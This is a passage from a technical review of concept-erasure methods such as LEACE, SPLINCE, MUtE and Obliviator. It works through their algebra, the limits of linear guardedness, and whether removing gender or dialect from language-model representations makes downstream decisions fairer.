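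p × (mean of h overall) = p × (mean of h among people with z = 1)

So the means are equal.

The theorem covers squared error, cross-entropy and the hinge loss of support vector machines, so it applies to most of the ways people train linear classifiers. For a continuous z such as age, it holds only for squared error.

The theorem doesn't cover accuracy, which isn't a convex loss. In the earlier example, the first group is at −1 and 1 and the second is at −2 and 2. Their means are equal, so logistic regression would give h a weight of zero. But a rule that answers "second group" whenever h is above 1.5 is right for three people out of four. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee everything the 2020 definition requires, though finding such a rule would take a method other than the usual training.

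### The LEACE formula

A linear change h → Ph turns the cross-covariance into P · Cov(h, z), so it removes z exactly when this product is zero. SAL satisfies this condition if it deletes every direction that covaries with z, and mean projection always satisfies it. Belrose and colleagues note that these methods had achieved linear guardedness without a proof. Many other matrices also satisfy the condition, so we can look for the one that changes h least, measured by the average ‖Ph − h‖².

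LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) finds it in three steps:

1. Whiten the data. Subtract the mean m and multiply by W = Cov(h, h)^(−1/2), after which every number has variance 1 and no two numbers are correlated.
2. Delete the directions that covary with z, which are the columns of W · Cov(h, z), at right angles.
3. Undo the whitening.

As a single formula, with Q for the orthogonal projection onto the columns of W · Cov(h, z), this is:

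h ← h − W⁻¹ Q W (h − m)

If some direction in h never varies, W has no inverse and a pseudoinverse takes its place.

Whitening makes it easy to see why no other linear change is smaller. Each number in h is a weighted sum of the whitened numbers, and so is each number in Ph. Since the whitened numbers are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the mean squared difference between two such sums is the sum of the squared differences between their weights. The whitened numbers can be rotated so that only the first few covary with z. To remove z, Ph must give these few a weight of zero, and the change is smallest when all the other weights stay the same.

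The argument treats each number in h separately, so the same P minimizes every distance that comes from an inner product, including those that give some numbers more weight than others.

### Why the projection is oblique

Earlier work had used orthogonal projections because they move each vector to the nearest point of a given line or plane. But the condition P · Cov(h, z) = 0 specifies only which directions P must delete, not the line or plane where the vectors end up.

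For two groups and centred data, we can write the three methods side by side. Let d be the difference between the group means and w the weights of the least-squares classifier for z:

INLP, one round: h ← h − w (w · h) / (w · w)

Mean projection: h ← h − d (d · h) / (d · d)

LEACE: h ← h − d (w · h) / (w · d)

LEACE moves each vector along the difference between the means, as mean projection does, but stops where the classifier's score is zero. INLP also moves each vector to where the score is zero, but along the shortest path, which leaves part of the difference between the means.

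For the eight applicants, d = (2, 0) and w = (0.5, −0.5). For an applicant with h = (a, b), the score w · h is (a − b)/2, and w · d is 1. LEACE therefore subtracts (a − b, 0), which leaves (b, b).

The three steps give the same answer for the applicant at (3, 1). The two numbers have variances 3 and 1 and covariance 1, so whitening moves this applicant to (1.69, 0.38). In the whitened data, the group means differ along (0.92, −0.38). Removing the component along that direction gives (0.38, 0.92), and undoing the whitening gives (1, 1).

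Mean projection would have replaced the first number with zero. LEACE replaces it with b, the second number. The two are correlated, so b is a reasonable estimate of the first number's original value. This restores no information about the group, since b is balanced across groups.

| Method | Applicant at (a, b) moves to | Mean squared change | Group means equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | both numbers become (a + b)/2 | 1 | no |
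| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 4 | yes |
| Mean projection | (0, b) | 3 | yes |
| LEACE | (b, b) | 2 | yes |
| LEACE with known z | (a − 1, b) in group A, (a + 1, b) in group B | 1 | yes |

Mean projection and LEACE both keep b, so a lender can still predict repayment without a mistake.

The last row is a variant for an owner who knows every person's z when making the change. It shifts everyone in a group by the same amount so that the group means become equal, which changes the representations less than ordinary LEACE does. Ordinary LEACE needs z only for the training data, so it can also be applied to people whose group is not recorded.

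A practical drawback of an oblique projection is that it can make a vector longer, which an orthogonal projection never does. LEACE cannot raise the variance of any coordinate of the data it was computed from, but it may stretch an unusual vector. When Belrose and colleagues first applied it at every layer of a language model, the vectors at some layers grew without limit. They solved this by mixing LEACE's matrix with the orthogonal projection matrix whenever the total variance rose. The mixture still removes z, because if two matrices send Cov(h, z) to zero, so does any weighted average of them.

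### Gender in BERT's vectors

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the same collection of biographies, again with a frozen BERT. They compared it with INLP and R-LACE, each deleting between 1 and 100 directions, and plotted how well logistic regression could still predict gender against the mean squared change to the vectors. Only LEACE reduced the classifier to chance with a small change, though R-LACE came closer than INLP. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster than R-LACE, since it needs only averages and covariances.

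Accuracy in predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The paper measures bias as the root mean square, across professions, of the difference between women's and men's true-positive rates. This gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The 77.3% apparently comes from a classifier trained on the original vectors, because the paper then reports results after refitting it on the changed ones. Refitting raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. So about two thirds of the improvement in fairness disappeared after refitting, even though gender was no longer linearly predictable.

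### Keeping the covariance with the task

LEACE makes no use of a task label. If the owner knows y, and y is correlated with z, then the directions that LEACE deletes may also carry much of what predicts y. Holstege and colleagues added a second condition to protect it:

P · Cov(h, z) = 0 and P · Cov(h, y) = Cov(h, y)

Their method, SPLINCE (called SPLICE in the first version of the paper), is the projection that meets both conditions with the smallest change to h. The second condition preserves the whole covariance vector. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) points out that preserving only its length is in general a weaker condition, because the vector's direction could still change.

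Repayment doesn't work as an example here because LEACE already preserves its covariance with h, which is (1, 1). Suppose instead that y records whether an applicant has a steady job, and that everyone whose first number is positive has one. Three people in group A have a steady job and one in group B does, so y and z are correlated. The covariance between h and y is (1.5, 0.5). LEACE changes it to (0.5, 0.5), while SPLINCE must preserve it. The only projection that deletes (1, 0) and preserves (1.5, 0.5) sends (a, b) to (3b, b).

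Both (b, b) and (3b, b) contain only b. A vendor who trains a new linear classifier on either can get the same predictions, with the weight on the first number three times as large for (b, b) as for (3b, b). Holstege and colleagues proved more generally that whether the projection preserved the covariance with y makes no difference after an unrestricted refit of the last linear layer.

The choice does matter when the classifier is left unchanged or is refit with a penalty on large weights (regularization). If an unchanged classifier scores people by half their first number, the scores are b/2 after LEACE and 3b/2 after SPLINCE, so a lender with a threshold of 1 accepts nobody after LEACE and half of each group after SPLINCE. In a regularized refit, the penalty favors information carried by larger values, because using it takes smaller weights.

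In the same example, SPLINCE changes the vectors more than LEACE does, with a mean squared change of 6 instead of 2, and it raises their average squared length from 4 to 10. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their method can distort h and sometimes fails in the middle layers of a model. They have no theory that predicts when preserving the covariance will help.

In their first experiment, z was gender and y was whether a biography belonged to a professor. They increased the correlation between the two in the training data but kept them uncorrelated in the test data. After each projection, they refitted the classifier with a penalty on large weights. As the correlation grew, SPLINCE increasingly outperformed SAL and LEACE, both in overall accuracy and for the combination of gender and profession where accuracy was lowest. A test with toxic comments in three languages showed the same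 pattern.

A second experiment changed the last layer of Llama language models, where the next step is the model's own choice of words. The prompts mentioned a profession, and the researchers measured how much likelier "he" became relative to "she". Each profession had one score for male stereotypes (high for "plumber") and another for factual gender (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). Before any change, one more point of stereotype multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.6 to 4.0, depending on the model. All three methods brought this down to between 0.79 and 0.88, where 1 would mean no effect. They differed in what happened to the factual score:

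| Factor by which one point of factual gender multiplies the odds of "he" | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

With SPLINCE, the use of factual information rose by more than half in the two Llama 2 models but fell by almost a third in Llama 3, so Holstege and colleagues' summary that SPLINCE increased or preserved it holds only for the Llama 2 models. SPLINCE beat LEACE in all three, but the model's behaviour evidently changed even though the covariance in the vectors was preserved exactly.

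### The same algebra in fairness research

Fairness researchers had solved a linear adversarial game exactly before INLP appeared. In *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*, Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti (2019) derived a closed-form expression for the best encoder when the encoder, task predictor and adversary are all linear. They also derived bounds on how much the encoder can keep about y and hide about z. They recommended it for pretrained representations, the same use as R-LACE and LEACE. On three sets of benchmarks, including photographs of faces, it balanced the two aims about as well as deep networks trained against an adversary. Their encoder can be any linear map, whereas R-LACE allows only orthogonal projections, but it needs a task label.

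Fair PCA addresses a different problem, compressing data into a few numbers with principal component analysis. In *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (2023), Kleindessner, Donini and colleagues keep only directions at right angles to the differences between the group means. For the eight applicants, (0, 1) is the only such direction, so the result matches mean projection. Belrose and colleagues list fair PCA, SAL and mean projection as the work closest to their own. All three can guarantee linear guardedness with suitable settings, but they change h more than LEACE does.

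The concept-erasure papers cite these fairness methods. Ravfogel and colleagues call the paper by Sadeghi and colleagues the closest to R-LACE, Belrose and colleagues discuss both it and fair PCA, and Holstege and colleagues cite fair PCA. Sadeghi and colleagues published half a year before INLP, so they could not have drawn on it. The fair PCA paper cites the prototypes of Zemel and colleagues and several adversarial methods, so it belongs to the line of work that began in 2013. Neither the R-LACE paper nor the LEACE paper describes its method as an extension of the fairness methods, so it is safer to say that the two fields reached similar algebra in parallel than that one took it from the other.

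## What a linear guarantee leaves open

The original goal of fair representation learning was to make h independent of z. LEACE only makes the group means of h equal, which stops linear classifiers trained in the usual way from using h to predict z. Suppose h is a single number, with half of group A at −1 and half at 1, and half of group B at −3 and half at 3. Both means are zero, so LEACE changes nothing, and logistic regression can only guess. But the rule "group B if the absolute value of h is above 2" is right every time, so h still carries one bit about z, the most possible with two groups.

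A neural network needs only one ordinary layer to find the group. Two ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero, can compute:

max(0, h − 2) + max(0, −h − 2)

The result is 0 for everyone in group A and 1 for everyone in group B, so a linear classifier in the next layer can separate the groups perfectly. Erasing z linearly in the middle of a network therefore doesn't guarantee that it stays hidden in later layers.

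### Two outcomes or more

The vendor's model is often linear, such as a logistic regression that predicts sentiment from h. Several earlier papers assumed that such a model could not bring back a linearly erased concept. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* found that this assumption holds only under certain conditions.

Under a linear guarantee, even a yes-or-no decision can still treat groups differently. For example, a lender who grants a loan whenever h is above 2 uses a linear rule, yet lends to half of group B and nobody in group A. Preventing this requires that both logistic regression and linear rules with a hard threshold fail to predict z.

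If the groups are equally large and no linear rule guesses z with an accuracy above ½ + ε, the lender's acceptance rates in the two groups can differ by at most 2ε. As in the argument of Madras and colleagues, this is because the lender's decision can serve as a guess at z, and a gap of g between the groups gives that guess an accuracy of ½ + g/2. The paper's limit is 4ε because it adds the gaps for "yes" and "no". In the example, the best linear rule is right for 75% of people, so ε is 0.25 and 2ε is 0.5, which equals the lender's gap. The groups need to be equally large overall, but they don't have to be equally large among people with the same y.

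The paper proves a similar result for information if y and z each have two values and the classifiers report only two levels of confidence, such as 80% and 20%. It also notes that accuracy can be high even when there is little information. A classifier that gives the correct group a probability of 51% every time has a loss of 0.97 bits, barely better than the 1 bit for guessing, but it always picks the right group.

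With three or more outcomes, the protection fails. Suppose an insurer puts each person in the price band with the highest of three linear scores: −h for the low band, 2 for the middle band and h for the high band. People with h = −1 or 1 get the middle band, while people with h = −3 get the low band and people with h = 3 get the high band, so the band reveals everyone's group. Each score has the same average in both groups, so a linear classifier trained on the scores would learn nothing about z. The leak comes from picking the highest score, which is not a linear operation.

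In the paper's example, each point is a pair of numbers, and the points form four clusters, one in each quarter of the plane, with the group alternating from one quarter to the next. A four-class linear classifier can predict the quarter, which determines the group. More generally, if straight boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one group, a classifier with one class per region can recover the group almost perfectly. This matters for language models because their last layer is a linear classifier with one class for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary.

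To test whether this can happen in real data, the researchers took BERT's vectors for short biographies, from the collection also used to test R-LACE and LEACE, and removed gender with R-LACE. They then trained a linear classifier to sort the biographies into artificial categories chosen to reveal as much as possible about gender. With four to eight categories, the category alone revealed almost all the information about gender. An employer would have no reason to use such categories, so the experiment shows that a leak is possible but doesn't show that an ordinary classifier of professions has one.

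### From the sample to new people

LEACE makes the group means equal in the data used to compute it, but other people's data will differ a little. To see how much this can matter, suppose h has 768 numbers, as BERT's vectors do. Within each group, the numbers are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the group means are 2 apart. A linear classifier can then guess the group with 84% accuracy.

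An owner with 1,000 people from each group deletes the direction of the difference between the sample means. Sampling errors in the 768 numbers form a vector of length about 1.2, which puts the deleted direction about 32 degrees away from the true one. An attacker with plenty of new data could still reach about 70% accuracy. With 100,000 people from each group in the owner's sample, the attacker would reach only about 52%.

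*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* leaves exact bounds of this kind to future work, but it tests R-LACE on biographies held out from training. For each of 15 pairs of professions, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart. The classifiers' predictions revealed little about gender. Two-way classifiers trained to reveal gender extracted more, which the paper attributes to R-LACE not generalizing perfectly.

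### Beyond linear classifiers

Several groups have returned to the older goal of full independence, now starting from frozen vectors. In 2022, two methods added kernels to R-LACE and SAL. They turn h into a longer list of features, as the MMD does, and then remove z linearly from that list. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) object in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this stops only attackers that are linear in the same features.

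In the example with one number, let the features be h and h². The average of h² is 1 in group A and 9 in group B, while the average of h is 0 in both, so linear erasure deletes h² and leaves h. An attacker can then recover h² by squaring h. Real kernels use many more features, but equal averages still do not prevent an attacker from combining the remaining features nonlinearly.

Two methods by Somnath Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, FaRM (2022) and KRaM (2023), train a neural network on the frozen vectors. Their losses come from rate-distortion theory, the study of how many bits it takes to describe data to a given precision. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) explain that the network spreads out the vectors of people with the same z until they are no longer correlated. They object that the network learns a one-to-one function, which can bring different people's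 vectors close together but can't merge them. Cerrato and colleagues had shown that a one-to-one function keeps all the information about z.

### How much perfect erasure can keep

Write h′ for the vector after erasure. If h′ is independent of z, then:

I(h; h′) ≤ H(h) − I(h; z)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about h that remains for someone who already knows z. Telling this person h′ cannot remove more uncertainty than that. Someone who doesn't know z learns no more about h from h′ than this person does, because h′ is independent of z.

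For the eight applicants, H(h) is 2.5 bits and I(h; z) is 0.5 bits, so h′ can keep at most 2 bits. LEACE turns (a, b) into (b, b) and keeps only 1 bit. A nonlinear method could reach the limit by mapping (3, 1) and (−1, 1) to one value, mapping (1, −1) and (−3, −1) to another, and leaving (1, 1) and (−1, −1) unchanged. Each of the four resulting values occurs once in each group, and h′ still predicts repayment without error.

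Pairing (3, 1) with (−3, −1), and (1, −1) with (−1, 1), would also hide the group and keep 2 bits, but it would pair people who repay with people who don't. The limit is on the number of bits, and an owner without a task label can't tell which bits a vendor will need.

Perfect erasure requires that h′ be independent of z and that h′ and z together determine h. Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, credits these two conditions to a 2025 paper by Chowdhury and colleagues. According to Saillenfest, the paper's method reaches the limit by pairing off vectors, as in the example. The method assumes that the groups share no vectors, that each group has the same finite number of them, and that their frequencies match. Vectors from a language model rarely meet these assumptions exactly.

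Making h′ independent of group also forces prediction errors when y is more common in one group. Suppose 60% of group A and 20% of group B repay, and the groups are equally large. Predictions based on an independent h′ must be positive for the same share r of each group, so they are wrong for at least |r − 0.6| of group A and |r − 0.2| of group B. These add up to at least 0.4, so at least 20% of all predictions are wrong, whatever the erasure method.

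### Matching whole distributions again

Saillenfest and Lemberger use the MMD, as Louizos and colleagues did in 2015, but apply it to an orthogonal projection of frozen vectors. Their method, LEOPARD, starts from a matrix U with r columns and makes this loss small:

γ · ‖ UᵀU − I ‖² + MMD( Uᵀh in group A, Uᵀh in group B )

The first term keeps the columns of U nearly orthonormal, so that P = UUᵀ is close to a rank-r projection. The program rounds P to an exact projection at the end. With more than two groups, the loss sums the MMD over every pair. The better of the method's two versions first makes the group means equal with an orthogonal form of LEACE, because a small MMD doesn't guarantee exact equality.

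The owner chooses r. With BERT's vectors for the biographies, Saillenfest and Lemberger's LEOPARD kept 150 of 768 dimensions. New neural networks then predicted gender with 55.9% accuracy, compared with 99.4% before erasure and 53.5% for always guessing the larger group. Accuracy in predicting professions fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. FaRM and KRaM lowered it further, to 55.6% and 51.4%, and hid gender no better by this test. However, they did better than LEOPARD on a second measure, the effort a network needs to learn to predict gender.

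MUtE (maximum utility-preserving erasure) also makes the groups' distributions equal, but without training a network. It repeats two steps:

1. Rotate all the vectors in the same way.
2. Within each group, replace every number with the value that has the same rank on a standard bell curve.

In the example with one number, −1 is in the lower half of group A and −3 is in the lower half of group B, so they end up at the same value, as do 1 and 3. After enough rounds, each group follows the same bell curve in every direction. Anyone who knows the group can reverse the steps, so in theory h′ loses nothing except z.

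The method has to know which group's ranks to use, so it predicts a new person's group from h, and some predictions are wrong. An applicant at (1, 1), for example, could belong to either group. Saillenfest shows that such errors keep the groups from matching exactly. In tests on real text, though, new neural networks trained after the erasure predicted the group about as badly as guessing. Accuracy in predicting professions fell from 80.0% to 70.2%. On GloVe, only 19% of each word's nearest neighbours (the closest 1% of the vocabulary) stayed the same, a large change for an owner who wants to preserve similarities between words. The figure was 13% for FaRM and 10% for KRaM.

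### Obliviator and its attackers

Akbari and colleagues measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

HSIC(h, z) = average over all pairs of people of k̃ · l̃

Here k̃ is the similarity between the two people's h, and l̃ is the similarity between their z, both adjusted so that each person's average similarity is zero. HSIC is large if people from the same group tend to have similar vectors. With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, it is zero only if h and z are independent.

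For two equally large groups, with l equal to 1 for two people in the same group and 0 for two people in different groups, HSIC is one eighth of the MMD. In the example with one number and the kernel exp(−(h − h′)²), where h and h′ are two people's numbers, HSIC is 0.124. HSIC falls to zero if an encoder keeps only the sign of h.

Their method, Obliviator, alternates between two steps. The first step trains a small network on the frozen vectors to lower HSIC between the network's output and z, while raising HSIC between that output and the original vectors, and also y if the owner knows it. The second step solves an eigenvalue problem to find functions of the output that covary strongly with what the owner wants to keep but not at all with z. The values of these functions become the input for the next round.

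The repetition matters. When the researchers trained a single network without the second step, accuracy in predicting gender stopped falling before it reached chance.

Akbari and colleagues had also learned not to rely on a single kind of attacker. After one early attempt at erasure, neural networks predicted gender no better than chance, while a support vector machine with a narrow kernel was right about 80% of the time. When they reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well, so the information had been there in a form that was hard for neural networks to learn. For the main results, they therefore trained three neural networks and seven support vector machines and reported the best score.

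By this test, Obliviator reached chance on all three datasets. With frozen BERT vectors, the best of the older methods tested stayed 8 points above chance for gender in biographies, and 9 and 12 points above for race in two sets of tweets. KRaM's gap on the biographies was about 3 points in Saillenfest and Lemberger's earlier test. The stronger attackers are a likely reason for the difference, though the two teams also trained the methods separately. The comparison did not include LEOPARD, so its 55.9% may also be too optimistic.

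Boddeti had already worked on kernels and adversaries for fairness in the 2019 paper with Sadeghi and Yu. Like the encoders of the 2010s, Obliviator balances a penalty for dependence on z against terms that preserve what the owner wants to keep. But its second step has a closed-form solution, and the language model stays frozen.

### A decoder that receives z

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, by Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), criticizes how Obliviator preserves information. A high HSIC between h′ and h does not mean that h′ keeps as much information as possible, because HSIC depends on the kernel. Rescaling h′ can change the HSIC without adding or losing any information.

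Simai and colleagues train an autoencoder on the frozen vectors instead, with h′ as the encoder's output. The loss is:

average of ‖ h − decoder(h′, z) ‖² + λ · HSIC(h′, z)

The decoder receives z so that h′ does not have to encode it, as in the variational autoencoder of Louizos and colleagues. Simai and colleagues cite that work and the adversarial encoders of the same period. They describe their contribution as an analysis of concept erasure, not a new way to enforce independence.

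If the reconstruction is perfect and h′ is independent of z, then h′ provably keeps as much information as any independent representation can. Perfect reconstruction means that h′ and z together determine h, so h′ reaches the limit H(h) − I(h; z). The proof assumes that h combines z with content independent of z. The biographies violate this assumption because professions are not independent of gender. In a simulation, small violations did little damage.

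The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find such an encoder. On BERT's vectors, new classifiers still predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, slightly above chance. But accuracy in predicting professions was about 74%, compared with 61% for Obliviator at the same level of leakage, even though Obliviator had the profession labels and the autoencoder did not. These figures come from the autoencoder's own developers.

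### What full independence costs

The results for frozen BERT vectors and the biographies can be compared, but small differences mean little because the teams used different attackers and prepared the data differently.

| Method | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
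| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| MUtE | about chance | 70.2% | Saillenfest |
| Obliviator without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
| Autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |

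When Belrose and colleagues retrained the classifier after applying LEACE, its accuracy in predicting professions fell by about one point. Even the best nonlinear method lowers accuracy by about six points.

The loss also depends on the language model. With vectors from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, the autoencoder kept 76% accuracy on profession when accuracy on gender was about 57%. Akbari and colleagues likewise found that Obliviator, when given the profession labels, caused only a mild loss on this model. They concluded that the trade-off partly reflects how a particular model mixes gender with profession, and not only how the two are related in the world.

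Removing a concept lowers accuracy on the main task more when the data are skewed. Akbari and colleagues removed race (in practice, dialect) from DeepMoji's vectors until attackers identified it correctly 55% of the time. Sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.4% to 74.5% when each dialect accounted for half of the happy tweets and half of the sad ones, but it fell from 72.4% to 57.8% when one dialect made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones.

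Obliviator took about eight minutes on one graphics card to remove gender from BERT's vectors. Two thirds of that time was spent lowering attackers' accuracy at predicting gender from 60% to chance. Someone who can tolerate a small leak could therefore skip most of the computation and avoid some of the loss in task accuracy.

### The case for stopping at linear removal

The main argument for linear removal is that language models may themselves store and read concepts as directions. Each block of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, first multiplies its input by matrices, and the last layer computes a linear score for each word. If a model reads gender only along certain directions, deleting them would prevent the model from using it, even if a specially trained network could still find traces. An owner would then avoid most of the losses in the table.

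Some evidence supports this view for gender. Saillenfest used MUtE to change the gender in vectors of short biographies and turned the vectors back into text. The gendered words matched the new gender 85% of the time. They matched 92% of the time with a linear approximation of the same change, so the nonlinear part was not needed for this purpose.

The results for race are less favorable. Saillenfest and Lemberger kept only 15 of the 300 dimensions in DeepMoji's vectors, and attackers still predicted race with 57.2% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. FaRM and KRaM, which are not limited to projections, reduced the attackers' accuracy to 53.7% and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%. If race were confined to a few directions, a projection that deletes 285 directions should have done at least as well.

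A model that reads h through linear maps can also recover z when no single direction reveals it. In the price-band example, three linear scores and a choice of the highest were enough, and a language model makes the same kind of choice among tens of thousands of words.

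## Whether removing the attribute makes decisions fairer

If h is completely independent of z, every decision computed from h satisfies demographic parity. *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a common assumption in research on text that fair representations naturally lead to fairer models. Much of this research measures fairness by whether a classifier recognizes the members of each class equally well in every group. This measure compares people with the same y, and demographic parity doesn't take y into account.

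### Equal sums with unequal terms

Elazar and Goldberg tried to prove the connection in an appendix to their 2018 paper. In their data, each group wrote half of the tweets for each value of y. They claimed that on such data, a classifier that uses a guarded h satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. They are right about demographic parity, because by "guarded" they mean that h is independent of z.

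For the second half, write t for a group's true-positive rate and f for its false-positive rate. Half of each group has a positive y, so a group's share of positive decisions is (t + f)/2. Demographic parity then gives:

t_A + f_A = t_B + f_B

Two sums can be equal even when their terms differ, so Elazar and Goldberg's conclusion that t_A = t_B and f_A = f_B does not follow from this.

Let h be a fair coin flip in both groups. In group A, let y equal h. In group B, let y be a separate coin flip. All four combinations of y and z are equally common, as in the tweets, and h is independent of z, so no classifier of any kind can use h to predict the group. Now predict y by h:

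| Group | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A classifier can give a positive decision to half of each group, yet make no mistakes in group A and do no better than chance in group B. The proof does not show that the decision h is independent of group among people with the same true label y. If the groups are the same size, someone who knows both h and y can guess "group B" when they differ and "group A" otherwise, and be right 75% of the time.

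The mistake doesn't affect the paper's attacker experiments, which measure leakage. Two years later, Ravfogel and colleagues, including Elazar and Goldberg, wrote in the INLP paper that hiding z does not in general give equalized odds or equal opportunity, but that hiding z correlates with such measures in practice.

When y is more common in one group, an owner can't have both kinds of independence and a useful h. Suppose a classifier has the same t and f in both groups, and shares p_A and p_B of the groups have a positive y. The groups' rates of positive decisions then differ by:

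(p_A − p_B) · (t − f)

Suppose a classifier accepts a fraction t of qualified people and a fraction f of unqualified people, and these rates are the same in both groups. It then accepts the two groups at equal rates only if they have equal shares of qualified people or if t = f, in which case it can't tell qualified people from unqualified ones. If 60% of group A and 20% of group B are qualified, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the classifier accepts 58% of group A and 26% of group B. This classifier can't be built on a representation h that is fully independent of group, because any classifier that uses only h must accept both groups at the same rate.

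### Recognizing women's and men's occupations

The biographies used to test R-LACE, LEACE and their nonlinear successors come from a study of decisions, *Bias in Bios* (2019). De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues searched an archive of web pages for lines that begin with a name and a phrase such as "is a registered nurse", and collected 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. They inferred gender from the pronouns. A classifier predicts each person's occupation from everything after the first sentence, as a recruiting program might do with candidates' websites.

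"Bias in Bios" measured the gap in true-positive rates for each occupation, which is the difference between the shares of women and men whose occupation the classifier recognized. It also proved that if the classifier recognizes a lower share of the minority gender in an occupation, that gender makes up an even smaller share of the people it recognizes. For example, if 15% of surgeons are women, and a classifier recognizes 60% of the women and 70% of the men, then women make up only 13% of the surgeons it finds.

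The gap in women's favor tended to be larger in occupations with a larger share of women, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.86 depending on how the researchers represented the text. Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Ms" narrowed the gaps without lowering overall accuracy, but the correlation was still 0.71 to 0.74. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a curtain, where the sound of a candidate's shoes can still give away their gender.

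Ravfogel and colleagues left the pronouns in and applied INLP to the vectors instead. They summarized the gaps by their root mean square over the occupations:

| Vectors | Accuracy, before and after | Gap, before and after | Correlation with share of women, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2%, 80.1% | 0.203, 0.124 | 0.894, 0.670 |
| FastText word embeddings | 78.1%, 73.0% | 0.184, 0.089 | 0.896, 0.425 |
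| Frozen BERT | 80.9%, 75.2% | 0.184, 0.095 | 0.883, 0.470 |

A modified version of INLP roughly halved the gap for two of the three kinds of vectors. In each round, its gender classifier learned only from members of one randomly chosen occupation. Ravfogel and colleagues explained that gender might be unpredictable over the whole dataset but still predictable within an occupation such as nursing, which is where a gap in true-positive rates arises. Their result therefore supports removing z within each class of y, but provides less evidence about removing it from the population as a whole.

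LEACE, which ignores occupations, narrowed the gap on BERT's vectors by only about a fifth after the classifier was refitted, though it reduced accuracy much less than INLP did. INLP ran for 300 rounds on vectors of 768 numbers, so its larger effect could come from working within occupations or from deleting far more of each vector. These two experiments are not enough to tell which.

### Leakage and gaps across eight methods

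Shen and colleagues measured both leakage and gaps on the biographies and on a set of tweets in which y is sentiment and z is dialect. In the training tweets, one dialect accounted for 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, while the test tweets were balanced. For every method, the attacker was a neural network of the same design.

The paper introduces two of the methods. Both use contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to place examples with the same y close together. They also add a term that mixes the groups, either overall or within each class of y. In contrast, a method called Gate explicitly gives z to the classifier and relies on balanced training to prevent its misuse.

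| Method | Leakage, tweets | Gap, tweets | Leakage, biographies | Gap, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.9% | 38.8 | 98.0% | 14.9 |
| INLP | 86.7% | 14.4 | 97.6% | 11.4 |
| Three adversaries | 78.8% | 9.6 | 88.6% | 9.4 |
| FairBatch (resamples the training data) | 88.4% | 9.4 | 98.0% | 10.5 |
| EO-GLB (reweights the training data) | 85.7% | 9.9 | 97.2% | 11.6 |
| Gate | 100% | 9.9 | 100% | 9.6 |
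| Contrastive, groups mixed overall | 54.2% | 11.9 | 76.3% | 15.7 |
| Contrastive, groups mixed within classes | 80.1% | 15.9 | 84.9% | 14.8 |

Leakage is the attacker's accuracy, and the gap is in percentage points. Gate reveals z completely but still has one of the smallest gaps on both datasets. On the biographies, the method with the least leakage has the largest gap, slightly larger than with ordinary training. Shen and colleagues suspect that contrastive learning performs poorly with 28 classes, because it did well when they kept only two occupations but fell behind the other methods when they kept eight.

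They report a correlation between the two kinds of fairness of 0.072 on the tweets and −0.222 on the biographies. A negative figure means less leakage went with larger gaps. They calculated these correlations by fitting a bell-shaped distribution to each method's five runs and drawing 20,000 points for each family of methods. The simulated points contain no more evidence than the runs, and the result depends on which methods the researchers include. They chose each method's settings by accuracy and gap, never by leakage. The table is good evidence that low leakage is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small gap, but it doesn't show what would happen if an owner took one method and removed more and more of z. Every method reduced the gap on the tweets, including the ones designed to hide dialect.

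Research on stereotyped associations inside language models has also found that they are only loosely connected to fairness in use. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared measures of bias in 19 language models with measures of fairness in applications and found that the two do not necessarily correlate, even after correcting for noise in the data and mismatched definitions. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, likewise argue that a model's associations and its fairness in use can be independent. However, Shen and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Jin and colleagues in which reducing bias in a model also reduced bias in its later applications.

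### When every group should get the best prediction

A classifier can also close a gap between groups by performing worse on the better-served group. A regulator who wants equal rates may accept this, but a hospital wants the most accurate diagnosis for each patient. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that removing z cannot help the hospital if its future patients resemble those in the training data.

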